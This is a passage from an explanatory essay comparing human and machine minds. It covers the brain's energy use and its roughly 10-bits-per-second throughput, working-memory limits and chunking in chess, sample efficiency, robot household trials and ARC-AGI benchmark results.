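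This comparison counts only the energy the brain itself uses. A brain also needs the rest of the body, and a person in a modern economy needs heating, transport and manufactured goods, which also use energy. Sharma puts the world's total energy use at 2 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2,500 watts per person. That is slightly more than a Rubin chip draws, though not all of that energy goes towards thinking.

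The common claim that brains are far more energy-efficient than computers depends on uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power. Sharma estimates that AI hardware manages about 10¹² operations per joule in ordinary use and a brain between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵, which makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times more efficient. He gets the brain's figure by dividing its estimated computing power by 20 watts, so any error in that estimate carries over. With Carlsmith's lowest figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s, the brain would manage only 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, half as many as the machine. Twenty watts is still remarkably little for everything a person can do, but nobody yet knows how much of the difference is due to better hardware and how much to better methods.

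Faster thinking also takes more energy. If a mind at human speed needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one that thinks 10,000 times faster needs 10¹⁹, and on Sharma's figure for ordinary use it would draw 10 megawatts. If the brain's computing power is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the fast mind would draw a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A data centre could power and cool such a mind, but a human body could not. The owner could also use the same computing power to run 10,000 minds at human speed. These would do just as well on work that is easy to divide, and the single fast mind would be better only where each step had to wait for the last.

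### Ten bits a second

Single neurons are slow, but the brain has so many that its total computing power is enormous. Surprisingly little of this power shows up in what people do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human throughput is about 10 bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits is a choice among 1,024. Meister told The Transmitter that the letters a typist produces in the next second could be any one of on the order of 1,000 different strings.

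The typing estimate begins with an expert who types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters to a word. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, found that a character of English carries only about one bit, so ten characters a second amount to about 10 bits per second. Characters chosen at random from the dozens of keys on a keyboard would carry five or six bits each, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

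Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving suggests that slow fingers are not the main limit on a typist's speed. Zheng and Meister chose it as a test because solvers inspect the cube first and only then start to turn it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions (the paper prints 10¹⁶, which must be a slip), so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, inspection took about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and turning took the remaining 7.3 seconds, or about 9 bits per second. If slow hands were the main limit, the rate should have been far higher during inspection than during turning.

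Zheng and Meister collected figures for many other activities, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube (record solve) | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
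| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects for half a second | 30 to 50 |

The figures vary tenfold, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the variation comes from the method. Researchers measure information by how hard something is to predict, so a better predictor gives a lower estimate. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, points out that the estimate of 39 bits for speech takes only the preceding syllable into account. With a large language model as the predictor, he got about 25 bits per second for English audiobooks read at about 163 words a minute. Zheng and Meister estimate 13 bits for speech at almost the same speed, 160 words a minute. Two reasonable methods therefore differ by a factor of about two.

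The input rate is much higher. Each of the eye's 6 million cone cells, which respond to colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second, or about 1.6 billion for the whole eye. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and conclude that people use about one bit in every hundred million. But the retina compresses the signal before it leaves the eye, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of about 10 million. The part of the brain that chooses actions therefore never receives the full billion, although even 10 million is a million times the output rate.

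### What the ten bits leave out

The main published objection is about movement. Xie and Alanwar report that Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of the body, which they believe occupies most of the nervous system's neurons. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

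Matt Angle quantifies the movement objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He considers 14 joints, each with ten possible positions, updated ten times a second, which takes about 465 bits per second to describe. Angle works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to want a high number. His calculation also treats every position as equally likely and independent of the last. The position of a walker's knee is highly predictable from where it was a tenth of a second earlier, so the true rate must be lower, perhaps much lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits per second.

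Zheng and Meister would reply that most of this variation doesn't count as information, because it makes no difference to the task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same. They also considered whether people might absorb far more unconsciously. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop altered visual brains, but Zheng and Meister calculate that they have learned only about two bits about the world. In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister concedes that the studies cover mostly conscious activity, and says he would like to find a case of fast unconscious learning but knows of none.

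Sauerbrei and Meister seem to disagree mainly about what should be counted, and Jiang suggests how both could be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn, and the spinal cord, the cerebellum, the sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest. The decisions carry little information, although the movements that execute them are complicated and exact. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) tried to isolate the decisions in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* and found even less information. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated that the capacity for selecting and prioritising information was 3 to 4 bits per second.

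Throughput also doesn't measure the quality of decisions. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion, and whether the move takes a second or an hour. A scientist may spend ten years deciding which of two theories is correct and produce a single bit. Ten bits per second therefore limits how many choices people can make, but implies very little about how good those choices can be or how much each one can achieve.

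The limit looks structural, since many of the figures come from champions who have practised for years. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could bypass it. Nobody has explained it. Zheng and Meister think the real puzzle is why people can follow only one train of thought at a time, when the eye processes a million points at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. Zheng and Meister tentatively suggest that the first brains steered small sea creatures towards food, and an animal in one place can follow only one path. If so, people inherited this limit on thought from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years before the first ape.

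### When faster thinking achieves more

Faster thinking helps most when thinking takes up nearly all of a project's time. Suppose a ten-year project involves nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A mind 10,000 times faster could do the thinking in about eight hours, but the experiments would still take a year, so the project would go only about ten times faster. If experiments took five of the ten years, it would go only about twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* is.

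In pure mathematics and much of programming, *p* can be close to 1, because a computer can check a proof or run a test almost at once. It is much lower for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, or for a telescope that takes ten years to build. But *p* isn't fixed, because a faster mind could reduce how much waiting the work requires. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would have 27 years of thinking time during a one-day wait. It could use that time to get more out of old data or to find the one experiment that would settle the question. It might also replace some experiments with simulations and run others in parallel. These methods would reduce the waiting, but they would not speed up the biological processes that a drug trial has to observe.

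Speed alone can be enough to win a contest that happens in real time. Zheng and Meister give the example of StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies without taking turns. Tournament organisers let programs play against people only if the programs are slowed to a human rate of action. Zheng and Meister expect machines to have a similar advantage on the roads, which engineers designed for drivers who process 10 bits per second. They suggest that once people no longer drive, the roads could be rebuilt for much faster machines, and people would then be wise to stay off them.

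Other people set the pace whenever a result needs their understanding or consent. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which models work shared between people and AI agents, adds up the time needed to pass information each way and puts the limit on human speech at about 20 bits per second. A faster agent can't shorten the time its human partner spends talking or reading. Xie and Alanwar cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, so a 100,000-word proposal takes about seven hours to read, even if a machine wrote it in a second. A good summary would take less time, but the reader would have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

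## How much a person can hold in mind

Someone who multiplies 347 by 286 without paper has to remember both numbers and every result so far while working out the next step. This relies on working memory, which holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. Most people lose track before they finish. Any problem with many parts causes the same difficulty, but a designed mind need not have it, because engineers can give a machine more memory.

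### From seven items to four

The most famous estimate of the limit is seven items, which the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956, partly because adults can usually repeat about seven unrelated digits after hearing them once. According to *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000), the number was probably a rhetorical device, and Miller was more interested in how people get round the limit by forming chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern that takes up one place in working memory although it has many parts. Few people can remember the letters FBICBSIBMIRS after one hearing, but someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember.

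Chunking makes working memory hard to measure, since a person who repeats seven digits may have grouped them into three or four chunks. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that make grouping difficult. In some, people see a large array of items too briefly to connect them. In others, they repeat one word while the items appear, which stops them from silently rehearsing the list. Cowan also looked for sudden drops in performance, such as the point where people counting objects become much slower. The results fairly consistently show a limit of three to five chunks, with an average of about four.

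People can't keep many new things in mind at once, but some psychologists doubt that one number can describe the limit for everything. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people can hold about eight digits, six words or four to five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. Grouping may explain the high figure for digits. The low figure for cubes is harder to explain, unless each cube counts as several items. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* argues that whether the limit is four or seven depends on what researchers count. Researchers have also long disputed whether the limit arises because memories fade, interfere with one another or compete for a fixed number of places.

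Mixing different kinds of things doesn't get round the limit either. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed people three items of one kind, such as colours, followed by up to nine others. People remembered fewer of the first three items as the total rose, whether or not the later ones were of the same kind, with no clear difference between the two cases. If colours and shapes had separate stores, adding three shapes should have harmed memory for the colours less than adding three more colours. Similarity did make the later items harder to recall.

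Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan compare the contents of working memory to pointers, which in a computer are addresses of stored data. On this view, a person holds only three or four pointers at a time, but each can lead to a large body of knowledge in long-term memory. This would explain how people can follow a novel or design a bridge with such a small working memory.

### The chimpanzee memory test

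In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported a result that seemed to show that human memory is worse than an ape's. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu saw five numerals on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. He then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid, and he got about 79 per cent of the trials right. None of the nine people who tried the task scored nearly as high.

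But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the people hadn't practised at all. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people became as accurate as Ayumu after training on the same task. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) describes a later experiment by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson in which two trained students beat Ayumu. These samples are very small, but they show that some people can do the task as well as Ayumu with practice.

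Collins also cites a 2022 review by Dwight Read and colleagues, who put chimpanzees' working memory at two items, give or take one, roughly the level of a child of four or five. They doubt that Ayumu's task measures working memory at all. If their figure and Cowan's are both right, an adult human can hold about twice as much as a chimpanzee. The tests for the two species differ too much for the exact ratio to be reliable, but human working memory is probably better than an ape's.

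### How a program searches for a chess move

Chess shows how a small working memory can limit a person. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and each allows about 30 replies, so looking two half-moves ahead (one move by each player) means considering about 900 lines of play. Looking four half-moves ahead means considering about 30⁴, or 810,000.

A simple chess program plays out these lines and scores each final position on factors such as which pieces remain and how safe the kings are. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will choose the moves that lead to the lowest score for the program and that the program will choose those that lead to the highest. It plays the first move that ends up with the highest score.

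The program can skip most of the 810,000 lines without changing the result. Suppose it has already found that move A leads to an even game at worst. It then tries move B and finds that the first reply it checks lets the opponent take its queen for nothing. B must be worse than A, whatever the other 29 replies lead to, so the program doesn't examine them. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. If the program always tried the best moves first, it would have to score only 30² + 30² − 1 positions, or 1,799. Real programs can't order the moves perfectly, so they score more positions. They also save time by giving up early on lines that look bad, at some risk of missing a surprise.

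LeCun uses chess as evidence that human intelligence is specialised. In the podcast interview that The Decoder reports, he says people "suck" at chess because searching the tree of moves takes speed and memory: "We just don't have enough memory capacity to do breadth-first tree exploration."

Memory may limit a person's search less than time does. Chess programs generally follow one line to its end, go back a step and try the next, whereas a breadth-first search stores every position at one depth before going deeper. The programs therefore need to keep only the current line and the best scores so far, which for four half-moves is a handful of items. A strong player can also picture the changing board, as masters do when they play blindfold. But at one line a second, 810,000 lines would take more than nine days, and even perfect pruning would leave half an hour's work for a single move. Extra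 memory does help a program, which can store millions of positions it has already scored and avoid scoring them again, whereas a person who compares ten lines may have forgotten the first by the time they reach the last.

### What a chess master sees

People play chess well mainly by limiting how much they search. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, and perhaps fewer. But masters consider good moves from the start, while weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

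De Groot also found that masters could reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 in the right places, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then put the pieces on random squares. The master lost his entire advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

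The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of four or five pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one chunk. With room for about five chunks, he could remember 20 pieces or more. However, a 1996 analysis of many such experiments found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. A random board still contains a few familiar patterns by chance.

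Masters sometimes recall more chunks than working memory should hold, so chunking can't fully explain their recall. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) cites experiments by Neil Charness in which players still remembered the patterns after doing tasks that normally disrupt short-term memory. The players seem to have stored the patterns in long-term memory within seconds.

Chase and Ericsson also describe an experiment by Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev with go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. People saw the same position twice, the second time turned by 90 degrees and with the colours swapped. When they thought the game was go, they remembered nearly twice as many of the stones that matter in go as of those that matter in gomoku, and the reverse happened when they thought it was gomoku. Their recall depended on their knowledge of the game they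 had in mind.

When masters recognize a familiar pattern, they also recall moves that have worked before, so they don't need to search through most of the possible moves. They can keep learning new patterns, and grandmasters have learned some from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess.

### How far ahead the programs are

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, so it is possible to estimate how a match between the best person and the best program would go. The highest rating any person has reached is Carlsen's 2882, according to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another, gave the program Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3792 for fast games in May 2026. If one player's rating is *D* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

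1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Here *D* is 910, which gives 0.0053. In 100 games, Carlsen at his best could expect about half a point, or one draw and 99 losses.

This calculation is rough because CCRL's ratings come from games between programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would change the prediction for Carlsen but not the predictions for those games. The choice of list also matters. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) lists the same version of Stockfish at 4081 for chess with shuffled starting positions, which would give Carlsen one point in about 1,000 games. Stafford says only that the best programs are above 3600. At 3600, Carlsen could expect about 1.6 points in 100 games. The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, but he loses almost every game in all of them.

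The programs don't need special equipment for this. CCRL adjusts its time limits to match an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue used 480 custom chess chips and only narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Even so, "suck" may be too harsh a word for how people play chess. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) compares chess with arithmetic, where a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess programs have a far smaller lead over people. Newman's explanation is that chess depends partly on judging patterns, which brains do well. Modern versions of Stockfish combine fast search with neural networks that judge positions.

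In chess, differences between people are about as large as the gap between people and programs. Stafford rates a strong club player at about 1800, which is 1,082 points below Carlsen's peak rating. That is a larger gap than the one between Carlsen and Stockfish on CCRL's May list, though Carlsen and the club player have the same kind of brain. Hassabis, in his reply to LeCun, finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all. He has a point about the range of human thought, but it doesn't contradict LeCun's claim that people search badly.

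### Eighty digits, but no more letters

Practice can greatly raise some memory scores. In the most famous case, reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, 1980), a student practiced repeating digits presented at one per second. Over more than 230 hours, he went from seven digits to 79, and he later reached 82.

Chase and Ericsson explain how the student, whom they call SF, did it. By the fourth day he could remember eight or nine digits and said he had reached his limit. On the fifth he passed ten. He was a keen long-distance runner and had begun to treat groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he gave it another meaning, such as remembering 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6.

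Turning digits into running times wasn't enough by itself. Another trainee, who used dates and times of day in the same way, got stuck at about 18 digits because she tried to keep all her groups in working memory, where she had room for only four. SF decided how to arrange his groups before he heard each list. He combined three or four groups into a larger one, and later combined the larger groups too, so that each had a known place in long-term memory. To test whether the groups were in long-term memory, the experimenters made him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds after hearing a list. He forgot only the last few digits.

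SF's working memory doesn't seem to have grown. He never put more than three or four groups together, and his memory for consonants didn't improve. Chase and Ericsson concluded that people can reliably hold only three or four units, however much they practise. Other people have reached similar levels with training. A second runner reached 68 digits with SF's method, and *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average memories who learned to repeat 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or objects and imagining these in familiar places.

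So the number of chunks looks like a structural limit, while their size depends on what a person has learned. SF needed hundreds of hours to learn one kind of material, and a chess master needs years. Someone starting a new subject has few useful chunks, and if the subject is new to everyone, no teacher can supply them.

### What paper can and can't do

People can work around these limits by writing things down. Multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper takes nine small multiplications and some additions, and each step involves only a few digits. Good notation also helps by packing a complicated idea into one symbol, which a trained reader can treat as a single chunk. In principle, a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation this way.

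Working from paper can take a lot of time, because people have to read the information back into memory before they can use it. Chase and Simon measured this delay by asking their three players to copy a chess position that stayed visible. The players took in roughly one chunk per glance, and whenever they looked back at the original, about three seconds passed between one piece and the next, with even the master averaging 2.8 seconds.

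A player with a notebook wouldn't forget anything, but would still search far too slowly for a game. At three seconds a line, going through all 810,000 lines of a four-half-move search would take 28 days. Perfect pruning would cut this to an hour and a half, but even then, looking six half-moves ahead would take 45 hours, and eight would take about 56 days without sleep.

Writing information down also doesn't let a person see many relations at once. Graeme Halford of the University of Queensland and three colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using graphs that displayed all the information people needed. The problems were about interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, fertiliser might help crops only when the soil is wet, which is an interaction between two variables. If this happens on clay but not on sand, the interaction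 has three variables, and so on.

People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance. Halford said in a University of Queensland release (2005) that all these levels of complexity are logically possible, but that the evidence suggests they are not "cognitively manageable". Forgetting the data can't explain the result, since people could look at the graphs. Clutter might explain some of it, because a graph of five yes-or-no variables has to show 32 combinations.

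A person could still get the right answer for five variables by calculating. They could subtract the 32 results in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number remained. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. Leaving aside random error, if the last number isn't zero, there is a five-way interaction. The person would know this without being able to picture how all five variables work together.

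Chunking can help with relations too, but people can't consider the parts of a chunk separately while they treat it as one unit. An engineer can think of speed as one quantity instead of thinking about distance and time separately. This frees a place in working memory for another variable, until a problem depends on distance and time individually and the engineer has to take the chunk apart.

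## Learning from little experience and passing it on

Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, argues that some of people's most impressive abilities are ways of coping with limits such as slow thinking and a small working memory. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he says that three limits define the problems human minds have to solve. People have little time to learn, only one brain to compute with, and no way to copy what is in one brain into another.

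### Why limits might make minds clever

People have to learn from few examples because experience can be dangerous and life is short. Someone who needed to see thousands of tigers to recognise one would be killed before learning to, and even a safe life of 80 years contains only about 700,000 hours. Griffiths adds that a short life affects when experimenting is worthwhile. Trying a new food is more useful to someone who will choose meals for another sixty years, which may be why children explore so much.

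Griffiths argues that people break problems into parts because their computation is limited. Any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that a solver would need a gigantic lookup table to find them. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They work in stages, such as finishing one side, and their whole method fits in a booklet. He concludes that subgoals are not essential to intelligence, since a mind with enough computing power could plan the whole solution. No real machine has that much power for most hard problems, though, so designed minds probably need subgoals too.

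People can't copy memories to one another, so what someone has learned is lost when they die unless they have passed it on. They do this by teaching, talking and writing, which lets knowledge build up over generations. Griffiths cites a suggestion that the structure of language, in which people combine a stock of words into endless new sentences, comes from having too little time to pass knowledge on.

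These derivations explain why such abilities are useful, but they don't fully explain why humans have them. As Griffiths says, all animals have the same three limits. Chimpanzees die younger than people, have smaller brains and can't copy their memories either, yet they have never developed writing or schools.

### What a good prior is worth

To learn from few examples, a learner needs a good prior, which is the set of assumptions it makes before seeing any data. A small calculation shows how much a good prior can reduce the number of examples needed.

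Suppose a young forager has to find out whether a striped animal is dangerous. Each clue she notices, such as a companion's alarm, is twice as likely if the animal is dangerous as if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, each clue then doubles the odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × 2

She wants to be 95 per cent sure, which means odds of at least 19 to 1. If she has inherited a fear of big animals with sharp teeth, she might start at 10 to 1. One clue then raises the odds to 20 to 1, which is enough for her to run.

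A learner with no such fear might consider a million equally likely rules about what to avoid, one of which is "avoid striped animals." The odds that this rule is right start at 1 to 999,999 and reach only about 17 to 1 after 24 clues, so this learner needs 25 clues where the forager needed one.

A bad prior is worse than none. Someone who starts out thinking the odds are a billion to one against the animal being dangerous needs 35 clues to conclude that it is. Inherited assumptions therefore help most in a world like the one that shaped them, and can mislead people elsewhere. For example, everyday experience suggests that moving things stop unless something keeps pushing them, and physics students have to unlearn this.

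Ancestry gives people an advantage in learning from little experience, although much of what they inherit is older than the apes. Griffiths compares evolution to "pre-training", the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. But people can't have inherited nearly that much data. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which could store at most 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. People must have inherited something more compact, such as ways of learning and a few expectations about objects, animals and other people.

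### Words heard and miles driven

People are far more sample-efficient than language models, meaning that they need much less experience to reach a given level of skill. The text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came to over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculated that reading it aloud without a break would take more than 5,000 years. Leading American companies rarely publish their figures, but Alibaba has said that it trained Qwen3, a 2025 model, on about 36 trillion tokens. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a generous assumption, hears about 73 million by the age of ten, and Qwen3 was trained on several hundred thousand times as many.

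The comparison makes machines look worse than they are, because the model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. The child, too, learns from more than words. If the optic nerve carries 10 million bits a second, a child awake 12 hours a day receives about 200 terabytes through the eyes in ten years, while Qwen3's training text is roughly 150 terabytes. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk and reason well, so sight can't explain the whole difference.

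Driving shows a similar gap. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By early that year, its cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads and billions more in simulation. At 25 miles an hour, the road miles alone would take 800,000 hours, which is 40,000 times as long as a teenager's twenty hours.

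Waymo did much of this driving to check that its cars were safe, and it needed them to be far safer than a teenager with twenty hours' practice. The teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do, so the twenty hours add only the last part of the skill.

### Moravec's paradox and the towel problem

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation, much like the one Bostrom later gave for eyesight, was that evolution had been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent.

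Robots in 2026 partly support Moravec's view, since they are much better at moving about than at handling things. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry the real test. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) counts folding a single towel among robots' trickiest tasks. A towel crumples differently every time, whereas running repeats much the same movement and is easier to practise in simulation.

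Figure, a Californian robot maker, tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never been in. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. The tasks included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. These are the company's own figures, but a success rate is more informative than the usual videos. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that such videos might show the one success in a hundred attempts.

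In the same test, a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9 per cent of trials. The internet supplied trillions of words for language models, but nobody had recorded how people handle objects on a similar scale. Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). Part of Moravec's paradox may therefore be a shortage of data, which money can fix. Even with the recordings, though, the robot failed 44 per cent of the time, which is far worse than most people would do with a towel.

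Few of the humanoids now on sale need this skill. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry site, cites an estimate of 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the growth in theme parks, shops and other public places.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Most tests reward both prior knowledge and the ability to learn. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a person or machine learns something new. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder rules, and a typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes.

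People average about 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from April 2025. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best verified score for a commercial model was 37.6 per cent, at $2.20 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

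The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name that replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. They require only basic expectations, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. People have these expectations before they start playing, so the design should suit them.

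If people take *h* moves to finish a level and a machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, apart from a small bonus for beating the human figure. A machine that takes 100 moves where people take 10 scores 1 per cent.

To get the human figures, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who each saw a game only once. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each one finished it. But people finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) at the 25 published games, which are easier than the secret ones. The value of *h* is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so a machine has to match successful players.

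When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Astra turned each game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

The result depends heavily on what the model retains between moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores in the standard set-up for three newer models. The table compares these with the highest scores that ARC Prize or Faisal reports.

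| Model | Standard set-up | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's set-up even with its reasoning effort set to none. This is a good reason not to compare scores from different set-ups, as many people did when they put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside an older model's 7.8. But OpenAI's set-up seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning from one move to the next. Even the standard score of 62.7 per cent is more than a hundred times the best score in March.

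Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but cost about twelve times as much per game. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid participants about $130 for 90 minutes, which comes to about $29 for twenty minutes, roughly the longest a game should take.

The score also doesn't account for what Astra learned before the game began. It had learned from an enormous amount of text, and its developers may have trained it on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour code for the puzzles without being given it. The results show that a machine with extensive training can now learn an unfamiliar game about as quickly as a successful human player, but not that it could acquire this ability from as little experience as a child has.

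### Teaching a million people, or copying one machine

A company that has trained one machine can make exact copies of it. AI Impacts' extract from Bostrom contrasts this with biological brains, which start out helpless and inherit none of what their parents learned. People have to learn through speech, text and demonstration, and by one estimate can take in or produce only about 10 bits a second.

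The value of this difference can be roughly estimated. Suppose a million people take a 100-hour course in household work, in classes of 20. If a learner's time is worth $20 an hour and a teacher's $40, each person's training costs $2,000 in their own time and $200 in teaching, for a total of $2.2 billion across the million people. Suppose training a robot model to the same standard costs a billion dollars, as much as Figure is spending on its recordings, and each copy then costs $1 to send and check. Training the model and supplying a million copies would cost $1.001 billion.

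In general, if teaching costs *p* per person, and a machine costs *F* to train and *c* to copy, machines are cheaper for any number of learners above

*F* / (*p* − *c*)

With these figures, machines become cheaper above about 455,000 learners. For ten thousand learners, teaching people would cost $22 million, while training machines would still cost about $1 billion. A machine that could learn from a hundredth of the data might need only $10 million of training, and would be cheaper above about 4,500 learners. Poor sample efficiency therefore matters much less when a skill has many users, because the developer pays for training only once, while people have to pay again for every learner in every new generation.

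The calculation leaves out the cost of the computers and robots. If the owner had to buy a $10,000 machine for each copy, the total would rise to $11 billion, five times the cost of the courses. A full comparison would then also have to include people's wages.

Copies of a program can also share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that update one another every hour, so that each knows what any of them has learned. A simpler version of this would help self-driving cars. A thousand of them on the road for 20 hours a day would collect Waymo's 800,000 hours in 40 days, and each could use all of that experience, whereas a teenager learning to drive can't absorb another teenager's practice.

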